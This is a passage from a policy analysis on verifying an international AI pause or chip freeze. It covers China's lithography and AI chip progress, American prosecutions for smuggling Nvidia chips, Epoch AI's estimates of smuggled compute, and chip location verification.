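These numbers don't reflect how hard it is to train models on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, but could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers present, and went back to Nvidia. It now plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia to run its models. China would have a strong incentive to fix the software during a freeze, and could do so without foreign machines. A freeze that China rejected might therefore slow its AI development for a few years, but could not make China pause.

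If China agreed to a freeze, inspectors would need access to plants at every stage. They could list most of the memory plants using Tom's Hardware's survey of the industry.

| Stage | Plants | Reason to monitor them |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | SMIC's 7 nm-class fabs and Huawei's own fabs | They make or could make Ascend and other AI dies |
| Memory wafers | CXMT's two fabs in Hefei and one in Beijing; its Shanghai fab, due to reach volume production in 2027; XMC in Wuhan | They can supply dies for HBM or slower memory |
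| Stacking and packaging | CXMT's Shanghai plant; Tongfu and JCET | They can stack memory or join it to processors |
| Possible later producers | YMTC's third fab in Wuhan; SwaySure in Shenzhen; Jinhua in Jinjiang | They make or plan to make DRAM |

Monitoring HBM alone would miss the 950PR if Epoch is right that the chip uses LPDDR. CXMT makes LPDDR in huge quantities for phones, so inspectors could not treat every shipment as suspicious. They would have to detect accelerators like this at the processor fab or the packaging plant.

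Inspectors would also have to allow for processors made in more than one fab. Suri describes "wafer bridges", in which Chinese companies split advanced production between plants to get around American controls on individual facilities. A plant that officially makes older chips could do some of the steps for an advanced chip. Inspectors should therefore cover every Chinese plant with immersion machines, starting from ASML's sales records, and track wafers that move between plants. If JP Morgan's estimate of SMIC's production time is right, they would also find up to eight months' worth of unfinished Ascend chips on the production lines.

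## Prototypes and forecasts of Chinese lithography machines

A ban on selling lithography machines to China would matter much less if Chinese companies could build their own. They are developing both immersion DUV and EUV machines. News about these projects is easy to misread, because a machine can exist for many years before it is any use to a chipmaker. At first light, the source produces light of the right wavelength. The first working chip comes later, and volume production later still, when a fab can print thousands of wafers with the machine at an acceptable yield. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a prediction platform, sets the bar for volume production at 140 wafers an hour for immersion machines and 90 for EUV. ASML's EUV machines took 13 years to get from the first samples to chip production at TSMC and Samsung, according to Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?*

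### The Shenzhen prototype

Potkin's *How China built its ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival the West*, a Reuters report of December 2025, revealed that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. Two people with knowledge of the project said the machine was generating EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip. The prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor. After failing to match the size of ASML's machines, the team made its own many times larger to get more power.

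The Chinese government wants the prototype to produce its first working chips by 2028, though people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. The Korea Herald instead gives 2028 as China's target for mass production, which would be far more ambitious. Reuters compares the 2030 date with analysts' estimate that China would need a decade to match Western chipmaking, but a few working chips in 2030 would leave China well short of matching it.

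Potkin's sources said that copying the machines would have been nearly impossible without former ASML engineers, many of them recently retired and Chinese-born. Since 2019 China has offered chip specialists working abroad signing bonuses that start at 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). One recruit received an identity card in a false name and then recognised former ASML colleagues who were also using aliases. Another recruit, Lin Nan, once headed light source technology at ASML. His team in Shanghai filed eight patents on EUV sources in 18 months.

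The team takes parts from older ASML machines and buys others second-hand from ASML's suppliers, sometimes through intermediaries that hide the buyer. It also uses restricted components from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components of DUV and EUV machines while cameras film their desks. If this account is right, some EUV components have reached China even though ASML has never sold an EUV machine there. The account gives some support to American officials' 2026 allegation that EUV components had reached China, but not to their claim that ASML shipped them.

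An agreement could slow a project like this by tracking used machines and spare parts, but detecting such a project would be harder. Thousands of engineers took part in the wider effort, yet the prototype had existed for most of a year before Reuters reported it. Intelligence agencies may have known sooner.

There has been little news of the machine since. In July 2026 Reuters still described it as years from production. In October Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing EUV machines but gave no date, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). Huawei is also trying to get more from older lithography by shortening the connections inside its chips. It hopes to match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031, though nobody can yet test that target.

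### Langdao Silex's light source

Langdao Silex, a start-up founded in 2024 by researchers from Tsinghua University, exhibited a prototype EUV source in Shanghai in October 2026 without switching it on. The company claims an output of more than 15 watts and over 100 hours of continuous operation. Its staff expect series production in three to five years. Its investors include SMIC Capital, according to *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026).

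Langdao's 15 watts are probably not comparable with ASML's figures. ASML measures power at the intermediate focus, the point where light from the collector mirror enters the rest of the machine. Langdao has not shown a complete collector, so Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* suggests that it measured at the plasma instead. Plasma emits light in every direction, so a collector misses some of it, and it also absorbs part of what it catches. If a collector caught 80% of the light and reflected 70% of that, 15 watts at the plasma would become about 8 watts at the intermediate focus.

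Langdao's other specifications support this suspicion. The source has a 1,000-watt laser, and the company says more than 2% of the laser's power becomes EUV light. At 2%, the plasma would emit 20 watts. For 15 watts to reach the intermediate focus, no more than a quarter of that light could be lost, but a typical EUV mirror alone absorbs more than a quarter. A 250-watt source with the same efficiency and the collector in the example would need a laser of about 22 kilowatts.

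ASML and its supplier Cymer took more than a decade to reach that level.

| Date | Power | Machine or test |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | About 10 W | ASML's demonstration equipment, at the intermediate focus |
| 2012 | Up to 11 W | Cymer source in early NXE:3100 machines, while exposing wafers |
| 2013 | About 40 W | Cymer test over extended periods, at the intermediate focus |
| About 2017–2018 | 125–150 W | Early NXE:3400 machines, at the intermediate focus |
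| 2018–2019 | 250 W | Commercial production |

If Langdao's claims are true, its source is at best about as advanced as ASML's were between 2007 and 2012, though the comparison is rough because measuring conditions varied. Cymer then needed about six years to go from 11 watts to 125–150. Langdao would have to improve faster than that from a lower starting point. It has the advantage of knowing the method works, but Tom's Hardware expects the source to be useful only in development equipment for the next three to five years.

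Even a weak source is useful, because Chinese researchers need EUV light to develop resists, mirrors and mask inspection methods. Langdao also says 90% of the source is of Chinese origin, but doesn't explain whether it is counting components or measuring their value. The other 10% could include the part that is hardest to replace.

### Domestic immersion machines

China's immersion DUV machines are much closer to use. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported in July 2026 that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making them and planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The company is Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, according to *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. The first customers should include SMIC, CXMT and the foundry Hua Hong.

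Aishengna took in teams from China's two main lithography companies, Yuliangsheng, which has ties to Huawei, and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE). SMIC has been testing Yuliangsheng's immersion machine since September 2025, according to a Financial Times report relayed by TrendForce (2026). SMEE was founded in 2002 to give China its own DUV machines.

SMEE's history is a reason to be cautious about the new machines. It built a prototype for 90 nm chips in 2011 but has never sold it in any quantity, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, a June 2026 analysis by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In December 2023 a shareholder announced online that SMEE had developed a 28 nm machine, then quickly deleted the post. An executive told Nikkei Asia that an SMEE machine still did not work properly after a year in a customer's fab. SMEE claimed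 in November 2026 that its simpler "dry" machines, which use no water film, had helped make more than 10 million wafers.

Aishengna's output is tiny compared with the roughly 130 immersion machines ASML plans to ship in 2026. Some critical parts still come from Japan, and late deliveries from Chinese suppliers are holding back production, according to bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML*. JP Morgan analysts point out that making a handful of machines does not show that they can process thousands of wafers reliably.

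Even so, these machines could affect China's AI chip output years before EUV does, because SMIC already makes AI processors with immersion lithography. Perhaps 25 machines as fast as ASML's could process all of SMIC's advanced wafers in 2026, so 25 machines running at a quarter of that speed could still process a quarter of those wafers, or 15,000 a month.

Accuracy is a bigger problem than speed for the Chinese machines. A 28 nm chip needs only one exposure per layer, but the finest layers of a 7 nm chip need repeated exposures that line up, and nobody has shown that the Chinese machines can align them. But an advanced chip also has many coarser layers, which SMIC could print on Chinese machines while keeping its ASML machines for the finest ones. CXMT could do the same with memory, which China needs more urgently than processors. Domestic machines would also weaken a ban on servicing ASML's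 equipment, since Chinese fabs could use them to replace some of the ASML machines that wore out.

### What an EUV machine still needs

The mirrors are probably the biggest obstacle to a Chinese EUV machine. Potkin's sources blame them for most of the gap between the Shenzhen prototype and ASML's machines. The Changchun Institute of Optics integrated EUV light with the prototype's optics in early 2025, but those optics still need a lot of refinement. Zeiss takes months to make its mirrors, and the subsidiary that makes them works only with ASML.

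The light source must become much more powerful and last much longer. Langdao's 100 hours are about four days, but a production source has to run for weeks. The stages are another difficulty. ASML's wafer stage is accurate to less than a nanometre and adjusts its position 20,000 times a second.

Chipmakers also need masks, resists and pellicles made for EUV light. Pellicles are thin films that keep dust off the mask while letting the light through. China has barely begun to develop EUV resists, and its companies supply less than 1% of the resists used with older DUV light. If these materials still came from Japan when a Chinese machine was ready, Japan could limit production by withholding them.

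Finally, engineers have to get everything working together in a fab, which may take longer than building the first machine. ASML could test its machines at TSMC, Samsung and Intel, the world's most advanced chipmakers. SMIC has no experience of EUV production and may not be able to buy the etching, deposition and measuring equipment for a 5 nm test line. Without that equipment, it might be unable to tell whether the lithography machine or another step had caused a defect in a wafer.

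### Forecasts and their record

Forecasts of Chinese EUV range from 2028 to the 2040s, partly because forecasters are predicting different milestones. Those who give the latest dates are predicting volume production or a fully developed machine. They include Frank Rohmund, the head of Zeiss's semiconductor business, and analysts at the bank UBS, whom Kyriasoglou and Engle cite in *China 15 years behind in developing top chipmaking tools*.

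| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | First working chips from the EUV prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the Shenzhen project | First working chips from the EUV prototype | 2030 |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis | Pre-commercial EUV machines | By 2030 |
| Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University | EUV machine for volume production | Unlikely before 2036 |
| UBS | Domestic EUV technology | Probably 2036 or later |
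| AI Futures Project | Volume production at 5 nm with EUV | 2037 to 2044 |
| Frank Rohmund of Zeiss | Developed EUV machines | About 2041 |
| AI Futures Project | Volume production at 7 nm with immersion DUV | 2032 to 2038 |

In November 2026, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that China's advanced chip technology was 10 to 15 years behind because it lacked EUV machines, according to 凤凰网's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026). He gave no date for when China would catch up. A country copying a known machine might close a 15-year gap in less than 15 years. However, ASML's chief executive had given the same range in 2024. If both estimates were right, China has been advancing only about as fast as everyone else.

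AI Futures Project explains its reasoning in the most detail. One method assumes that China will need the same 23 years that passed between the founding of the American EUV consortium in 1997 and TSMC's first 5 nm production with EUV in 2020. China would then reach 5 nm production in 2038 if the count starts in 2015, when a Chinese industrial plan made EUV a goal, or in 2044 if it starts in 2021, when Huawei took a central role. The other method treats the Shenzhen prototype as equivalent to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008. ASML's customers needed another 12 to 14 years to reach 5 nm production, so China would reach it between 2037 and 2039.

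The group treats these dates as starting points and lists reasons China could get there earlier or later. China can skip ASML's dead ends, such as using xenon instead of tin, and may steal trade secrets or use AI to write software. The latest round of its national chip fund is worth $48 billion. But China's suppliers have much less experience than Zeiss and Trumpf had when they began work on EUV.

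The forecast date for immersion machines may be too late, because the forecast assumes that lithography alone determined how long ASML's customers took to start production. ASML had a machine capable of 7 nm production in 2015, but TSMC began making 7 nm chips only in 2018. A chipmaker also needs a working process and customers for the chips, and SMIC already has both. The EUV forecast is more reliable, because China would have to develop the machine and the production process together.

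Past predictions of China's progress have often been too optimistic. A government roadmap called for domestic immersion machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. Production of immersion machines began more than a year late. In March 2025, AleksandarK's *China Develops Domestic EUV Tool, ASML Monopoly in Trouble* reported that Huawei would begin trial production with an EUV machine that year and mass production in 2026. Tom's Hardware notes that no primary source ever confirmed this.

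Sceptics have also underestimated China's progress. Fouquet said in April 2025 that China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV technology, but the Shenzhen prototype was already producing light. He could still be right if he meant a commercial machine.

China seems most likely to make its first EUV chip around 2030 and to reach volume production in the second half of the 2030s, though the second date could be off by several years. The date of volume production matters far more to a pause that China refuses to join, because SMIC can already make millions of AI dies a year with immersion machines, and an EUV machine that printed only a few wafers a day would add little. But a Chinese machine could be useful without matching ASML's. Didier Scemama, an analyst at Bank of America, told Nikkei Asia that one could be uncompetitive and still "good enough for China".

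### Whether controls speed up substitution

Dassen's warning that controls will backfire is common among companies that sell to China. According to Xataka's *ASML advierte*, Fouquet told the Financial Times that trying to strangle China too much could create a competitor. Rohmund says the restrictions speed up Chinese innovation. Both men's companies would lose sales under tighter controls. Fouquet also told investors in October 2026 that the chance of a major Chinese competitor was "pretty low", according to Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’*.

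The argument still deserves to be taken seriously, because a new machine improves mainly through use in a fab, and a chipmaker that can buy from ASML has no commercial reason to use a worse machine. In 2023 a Chinese executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had ever dared to run a domestic lithography machine in its fab. Since then SMIC and CXMT have accepted lower yields to try Chinese equipment of various kinds. Chipmakers also help local suppliers improve by giving them production data from foreign machines. The combined revenue of China's five largest toolmakers rose by 473% between 2019 and 2024.

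Most of that success was in etching, deposition and other steps where China already had capable companies. Lithography is the exception, and CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* argues that Chinese efforts have not meaningfully narrowed the gap. China also wanted its own machines long before the controls. The state set up SMEE's first project in 2002, and the roadmap that set the EUV target goes back to the 2015 industrial plan, four years before the Dutch blocked the first EUV sale. Potkin's sources, who had no obvious reason to please Washington, said the restrictions had slowed China for years.

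The effect probably differs between the two kinds of machine. Refusing to sell EUV machines to China has very likely delayed its progress on balance, because it has had no complete machines to copy and no experience running them, while the refusal added only some urgency to a goal it already had. A ban on immersion machines could more plausibly speed up substitution, because it would push Chinese fabs towards Aishengna just as Aishengna has something to sell.

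Fouquet would instead keep selling China older technology. ASML's immersion machines for the Chinese market use a platform from 2015, and the company has since gone through eight further generations. Continued sales may keep Chinese fabs dependent on ASML, but these machines can make 7 nm AI chips. A government that wanted to limit China's output over the next few years would therefore favour a ban, while one planning a pause of ten years or more would have to worry about the domestic industry that a ban would encourage.

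If China joined a freeze, the agreement could let its fabs buy ASML's immersion machines, under inspection, to make phone and car chips. The fabs would then have less reason to buy from Aishengna. But the draft treaty requires the Executive Council to approve every sale by consensus, so the United States could block a sale, and a single veto would give China a reason to continue its own programme.

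## Court cases and estimates of chip smuggling

China can also get advanced chips by smuggling them in from abroad. Nvidia's accelerators have reached Chinese buyers in large numbers despite the export controls, and American prosecutors have described how some of them got there. These cases matter to a pause because an agreement like the draft treaty would need nearly every AI chip to go to a declared data centre.

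### The main American cases

The largest case became public in March 2026, when prosecutors unsealed an indictment of three men connected with an American server maker, which NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* identifies as Super Micro Computer. One of them, Yih-Shyan Liaw, co-founded the company. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the men had a company in Southeast Asia order about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. The servers often travelled from the United States through Taiwan to Southeast Asia, where a logistics firm repacked them for China. At least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025. The defendants allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas for inspectors to find.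 Liaw has pleaded not guilty.

An investigation called Operation Gatekeeper involved fewer chips but has produced convictions. Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* says Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, with more than $50 million in funding from China. Two other men face charges, and workers for one of them allegedly relabelled GPUs in American warehouses with the name of a fake company.

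In October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles. The Department of Justice accuses him of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). The Los Angeles Times reports that the servers went through Malaysia and Singapore, where exports needed no American licence, and that prosecutors name the Chinese government as a buyer (*California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*, 2026). In one order, Lui paid about $7.6 million for 27 servers with H100 chips.

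The first two chip counts in the table come from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The count for Lui is a rough estimate from the price of that one order, assuming the usual eight GPUs per server.

| Case | Value | Chips | Transit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liaw and two others | $2.5 billion ordered; at least $510 million sent to China | About 80,000 ordered | Taiwan, Southeast Asia | Charges pending; one defendant was a fugitive in March 2026 |
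| Hsu and Hao Global | At least $160 million, including failed attempts | 1,776 believed to have reached China | Hong Kong and other places | Guilty pleas |
| Lui | More than $300 million | About 8,500 | Malaysia, Singapore | Charges pending |

By November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Taiwan indicted another nine people in September over exports of Nvidia's B300 chips (Tom's Hardware, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*).

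Another large case has led to no charges so far. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs from 2023 to late 2025, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and the Justice Department later took over. Megaspeed says it complies with all laws. If the other roughly 50,000 GPUs went to China, this case would rival Liaw's in computing power, but nobody has shown publicly where they are.

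### Estimates of the total

Court cases cover only the smuggling that investigators have found and can hope to prove. They also come late. Prosecutors charged Lui two years after most of the shipments he is accused of making, and Epoch AI's list of allegations, published five months before he was charged, does not include his case by name. To estimate the total, researchers have to guess how much smuggling is still undiscovered.

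The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips (CNAS, 2025). Sellers who stated their stock claimed an average of about 1,200 GPUs per server listing and 400 per card listing, which implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable, and sellers of illegal exports have reasons to exaggerate. Its model, which also used press reports, gave a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips smuggled in 2024 (CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S* (2025)), with a central estimate of about 140,000.

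Epoch AI made two estimates of the total through 2025. One begins with allegations in indictments and the press, which add up to about 157,000 chips. Many are newer and faster than the H100, so together they equal about 282,000 H100s. In simplified form, the calculation is:

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

Liaw's case and Megaspeed account for about nine-tenths of the 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch assumes that 50% to 100% of Liaw's servers and 0% to 100% of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China. Using the midpoints of those ranges reduces the total to about 191,000, and a further 20% discount for inaccurate reports leaves 153,000. If investigators and journalists have found a quarter of all smuggling, the total is about 610,000. Epoch's full simulation, which varies all these numbers at once, gives a median of 530,000.

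The detection rate affects the total most and has the least evidence behind it. Epoch based its central value of about 25% partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. In the simplified calculation, a rate of 10% would raise the total to 1.5 million, and a rate of 60% would lower it to about 255,000. Smuggling for a government might be harder to detect than tax evasion, because the government can protect smugglers as well as pay them.

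The second estimate multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each one sells, then adds an allowance for chips that bypass dealers. Its median is 700,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch combines the two results into a central estimate of 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This range is probably too narrow, because Epoch averages random draws from the two models as if their errors were unrelated, even though some of the same chips appear in the evidence for both.

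Other work points to a similar scale, though much of it shares the same data. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents by extending the Center for a New American Security's figure for 2024, and Epoch's dealer model is also partly based on that study. Customs records provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If the $3.2 billion gap consisted of servers like those in Liaw's case, it would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents from Malaysia alone. Trade records can disagree for reasons other than smuggling, and some of these servers may already be in the court cases. Still, the gap is good evidence that smuggling far exceeds the few thousand chips covered by guilty pleas.

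### A small leak with a large capacity

Smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025, based on the central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI puts legal imports and domestic production together at roughly 1.2 million, including only about 220,000 from the H20s that Nvidia sold legally before April 2025. The smuggled chips match about nine months of Huawei's expected output for 2026.

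Smuggled chips are a much smaller part of world supply. At its expected 2026 rate, Nvidia would produce the smuggled total in less than two weeks. Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips with TSMC, shipped three times the smuggled total of computing power in the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's count. American officials could reasonably call export controls a success if the controls kept China far behind, even if 3% of the world's stock was smuggled.

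For a pause, the absolute number of leaked chips matters more. The capacity of a group of chips over 100 days is:

operations = number of H100s × 989 × 10¹² per second × ½ × 8.64 million seconds

The factor of one-half allows for the time chips spend waiting for data. Over the whole period, one H100 performs about 4.3 × 10²¹ operations, compared with the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴.

| Chips | Operations in 100 days | Multiple of the draft treaty's limit |
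|---|---|---|
| 216 (Lui's order of 27 servers) | 9 × 10²³ | 0.9 |
| 1,776 (Hsu's case) | 8 × 10²⁴ | 8 |
| 66,000 (a tenth of the central estimate) | 2.8 × 10²⁶ | 280 |
| 290,000 (low estimate) | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 1,200 |
| 660,000 (central estimate) | 2.8 × 10²⁷ | 2,800 |
| 1.6 million (high estimate) | 6.8 × 10²⁷ | 6,800 |

One order worth $7.6 million could provide enough chips to break the treaty in about 108 days. The chips in Hsu's case could train DeepSeek-R1 almost twice in 100 days. All 100,000 smuggled chips together could do about as much computation as Fithian estimates for GPT-6 Astra, if they were as fast as Nvidia's average product.

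The last comparison exaggerates the danger, because the smuggled chips are spread among many owners. Gathering most of them in one place, or linking them over long distances, would take a large effort, probably by the state. A model the size of DeepSeek-R1 would not by itself threaten a pause, since such models already exist. The draft treaty sets its limit low because better training methods may make small runs more dangerous. If governments chose a limit of 10²⁷ instead, a violator would need about a third of the smuggled chips for a 100-day run, so ordinary smuggling would be a much smaller problem.

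If chip production continued under monitoring, inspectors would have to account for almost every chip to enforce a tight limit on training. If factories made 10 million H100-equivalents a year and inspectors lost track of 0.01% of them, 1,000 would go missing each year. In 100 days, those chips could do more than four times the permitted amount of training. Nothing in the export-control record suggests that governments can track chips that well, although they have never had inspectors at the factories.

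### The black market during a freeze

Most of the smuggling that prosecutors describe depends on new servers. A production freeze would cut off the supply once stocks ran out. A company could then no longer order thousands of new servers for a data centre it did not have, and smugglers would have to get chips from existing owners.

Those owners would have good reason to sell. Smuggled chips already cost about 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price in China, according to Epoch AI, and in a freeze prices would probably rise everywhere as demand grew and nobody could make more. A dishonest employee might be able to report a working chip as broken and sell it for more than several years' salary. Inspectors would therefore need to see failed chips and supervise their destruction to prevent such sales.

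High prices would deter companies more than governments. About 234 H100s can reach 10²⁴ operations in 100 days, and they would cost around $7 million at mid-2025 prices. Even if a freeze raised the price tenfold, they would cost about $70 million, which is little for a state that believes the result is vital to its security.

A freeze would also give owners a reason to hide chips they already have. Declared chips would come under inspection, and under the hardwired pause their owners would eventually have to retire them. Undeclared chips would avoid both and become more valuable as others wore out. The smuggled chips in China are the obvious ones to hide, since the United States does not know how many there are. Beijing could declare 400,000 of them and hide several hundred thousand more, and both the declared number and the true total would fit within Epoch's range. A promise not to prosecute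 people who declared smuggled chips might help, but it would not persuade a government that wanted a reserve.

China's cooperation could considerably reduce the trade in smuggled chips. Selling them is legal there, and dealers advertise them on social media. *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, a Financial Times investigation, quotes one distributor as saying, "It's like a seafood market." If China banned the trade, open advertising would stop and large deals would become riskier. But researchers would lose the listings and interviews they use to estimate smuggling, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the trade had shrunk or become better hidden.

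### Checking where a chip is

Location verification tests whether a chip is where its owner says. In the version based on response times, a trusted server sends the chip a random message. The chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so the time taken limits how far away the chip can be:

greatest distance = speed of light × response time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 17 milliseconds to reply. Delaying the reply can make a chip seem farther away but not closer. The main security concern in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is that an owner could cheat by extracting the chip's secret key and putting it in a device near the server.

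This test would probably have exposed the scheme in Liaw's case, because the replicas could not have responded and the real servers would have responded too slowly from China. It would also have flagged Lui's servers, but only if officials treated a missing response as a warning, because a smuggler could keep a chip disconnected from the testing server. Officials would learn that the chips were missing but would not get them back.

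Opinions in the industry differ on whether chipmakers can soon track their chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia's staff had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has since said it will require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report processors' locations for government audits (Eastland). That makes Foster's account more believable, though it is easier to report the locations of honest customers' chips than to stop a government from faking them.

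Response times are too imprecise to verify a pause on their own. They can show that a chip has left Malaysia for China, but not that it has moved from a declared data centre to a secret one in the next town. Inspectors would still have to count the chips and watch the exits with cameras. Most existing chips also lack a secure mechanism of this kind, and people hiding chips will not install one voluntarily.

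### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would not necessarily require any of this. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would let the Commerce Department choose among response-time checks, periodic on-site audits, certifications by American companies that control the chips, and other methods. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. In early December it was still awaiting passage as part of the defence bill, as was the MATCH Act.

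What the bill would have caught depends on the department's choice. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's version allows periodic audits without requiring surprise visits. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but Liaw's case supports the concern, because the defendants allegedly prepared their replicas for a company audit and a government inspection. Short-notice audits in which inspectors switched on a random sample of servers would have been much harder to fool.

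The bill would also make companies report credible information that their chips have been diverted. With such a duty in place, officials might have learned of the gap in Megaspeed's numbers sooner. However, the committee's version covers only chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, and gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement. Some of the chips in Operation Gatekeeper supposedly had American buyers, so a smuggler could have obtained them untracked unless Nvidia put the mechanism in every chip it sold. A pause would also need tracking inside the United States, because American companies own much of the hardware that an agreement would have to control.

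### Licences, inspectors and resale records

The November 2026 export rule closes part of the route that Lui allegedly used. According to MeriTalk, it requires licences for AI chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts American companies that meet reporting requirements. If the rule had been in force then, officials could have questioned his buyers before the servers left. Smugglers could still route chips through other countries or deceive licensing officers with false papers.

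More investigators could make those checks more effective. Prosecutors say the company in Liaw's case lacked the capacity to store or use the servers it bought. An official who compared its orders with its buildings and electricity supply might have stopped the scheme early. According to Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which would make such checks, has a budget that is only a fraction of the money involved in the smuggling. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, argues that automatic location checks would let the bureau concentrate on suspicious buyers.

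Fast enforcement matters more for a pause than for export controls. By November 2026, Megaspeed had been under investigation for nearly two years, if not longer. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, yet a Malaysian subsidiary reportedly received large shipments for eight more months (Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*). Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission. In nearly two years, someone violating a pause could complete several 100-day training runs, and a later conviction would not undo them. Inspectors would need the power to enter a site and shut down chips on suspicion, before they had enough evidence for a trial.

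Resale tracking would require owners to report every sale of a chip, with its serial number and the new owner's name. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a register of chip locations, but only two include measures to detect illegal trade. A register alone would probably have missed the schemes that used false buyers, because the paperwork would have matched. It would work better if inspectors also visited a random sample of buyers and asked to see the chips. During a freeze, a register would be easier to maintain because no new chips would enter it, and every disappearance would be a reason to investigate.

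Insiders could reveal smuggling that the records don't show. These schemes involved warehouse workers, shipping companies and brokers, any of whom might have reported them for a large enough reward. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would pay people who report export violations and protect them from retaliation (Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*). Rewards would probably work best against private smugglers. A worker in a secret government programme would take a far greater risk by talking, so an agreement would have to offer a safe way out of the country as well as money.

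## Chip counts and the US–China balance under a production freeze

Smuggled chips are a small part of the world's stock of AI chips. At the end of 2025 that stock had the computing power of about 20 million H100s, and the total has probably more than doubled since. A production freeze would leave all of these chips in place, most of them in the United States. Developers could still train models larger than today's, so a freeze would need a separate limit on training. China would also have to accept a large deficit in computing power for as long as the freeze lasted.

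### How many chips there are

Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million, which Koopmanschap and Barten use as a count of chips, measures computing power in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total. The number of physical chips is different because newer chips are much faster than the H100. Nvidia's expected output for 2026, for example, is 5.9 million chips but 23 million H100-equivalents. Inspectors would therefore have fewer chips to count than the 20.2 million figure suggests, but each missing chip would matter more.

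Epoch traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to a named company and attributed another 1.12 million to Chinese customers. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to other owners, some of them known smaller companies and some unidentified.

These are estimates from company accounts, analysts and press reports. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its figures a 90% range that spans a factor of about two. It covers only Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, so it leaves out smaller Chinese designers such as Cambricon. It also rates chips by their theoretical peak speed, which probably overstates how well Huawei's perform.

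The stock has grown a lot since that count. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025, so about 13.5 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents arrived that year. The total computing power of the chips added each year has grown about 2.5-fold annually since 2024, down from roughly sixfold growth in 2023, according to Epoch AI. At the 2.5-fold rate, about 34 million H100-equivalents would arrive in 2026, bringing the total to 54 million by the end of the year. This is only an extrapolation, but it fits the 23 million expected from Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips.

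### What the existing chips could train

One million H100s running for 100 days, at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, could perform:

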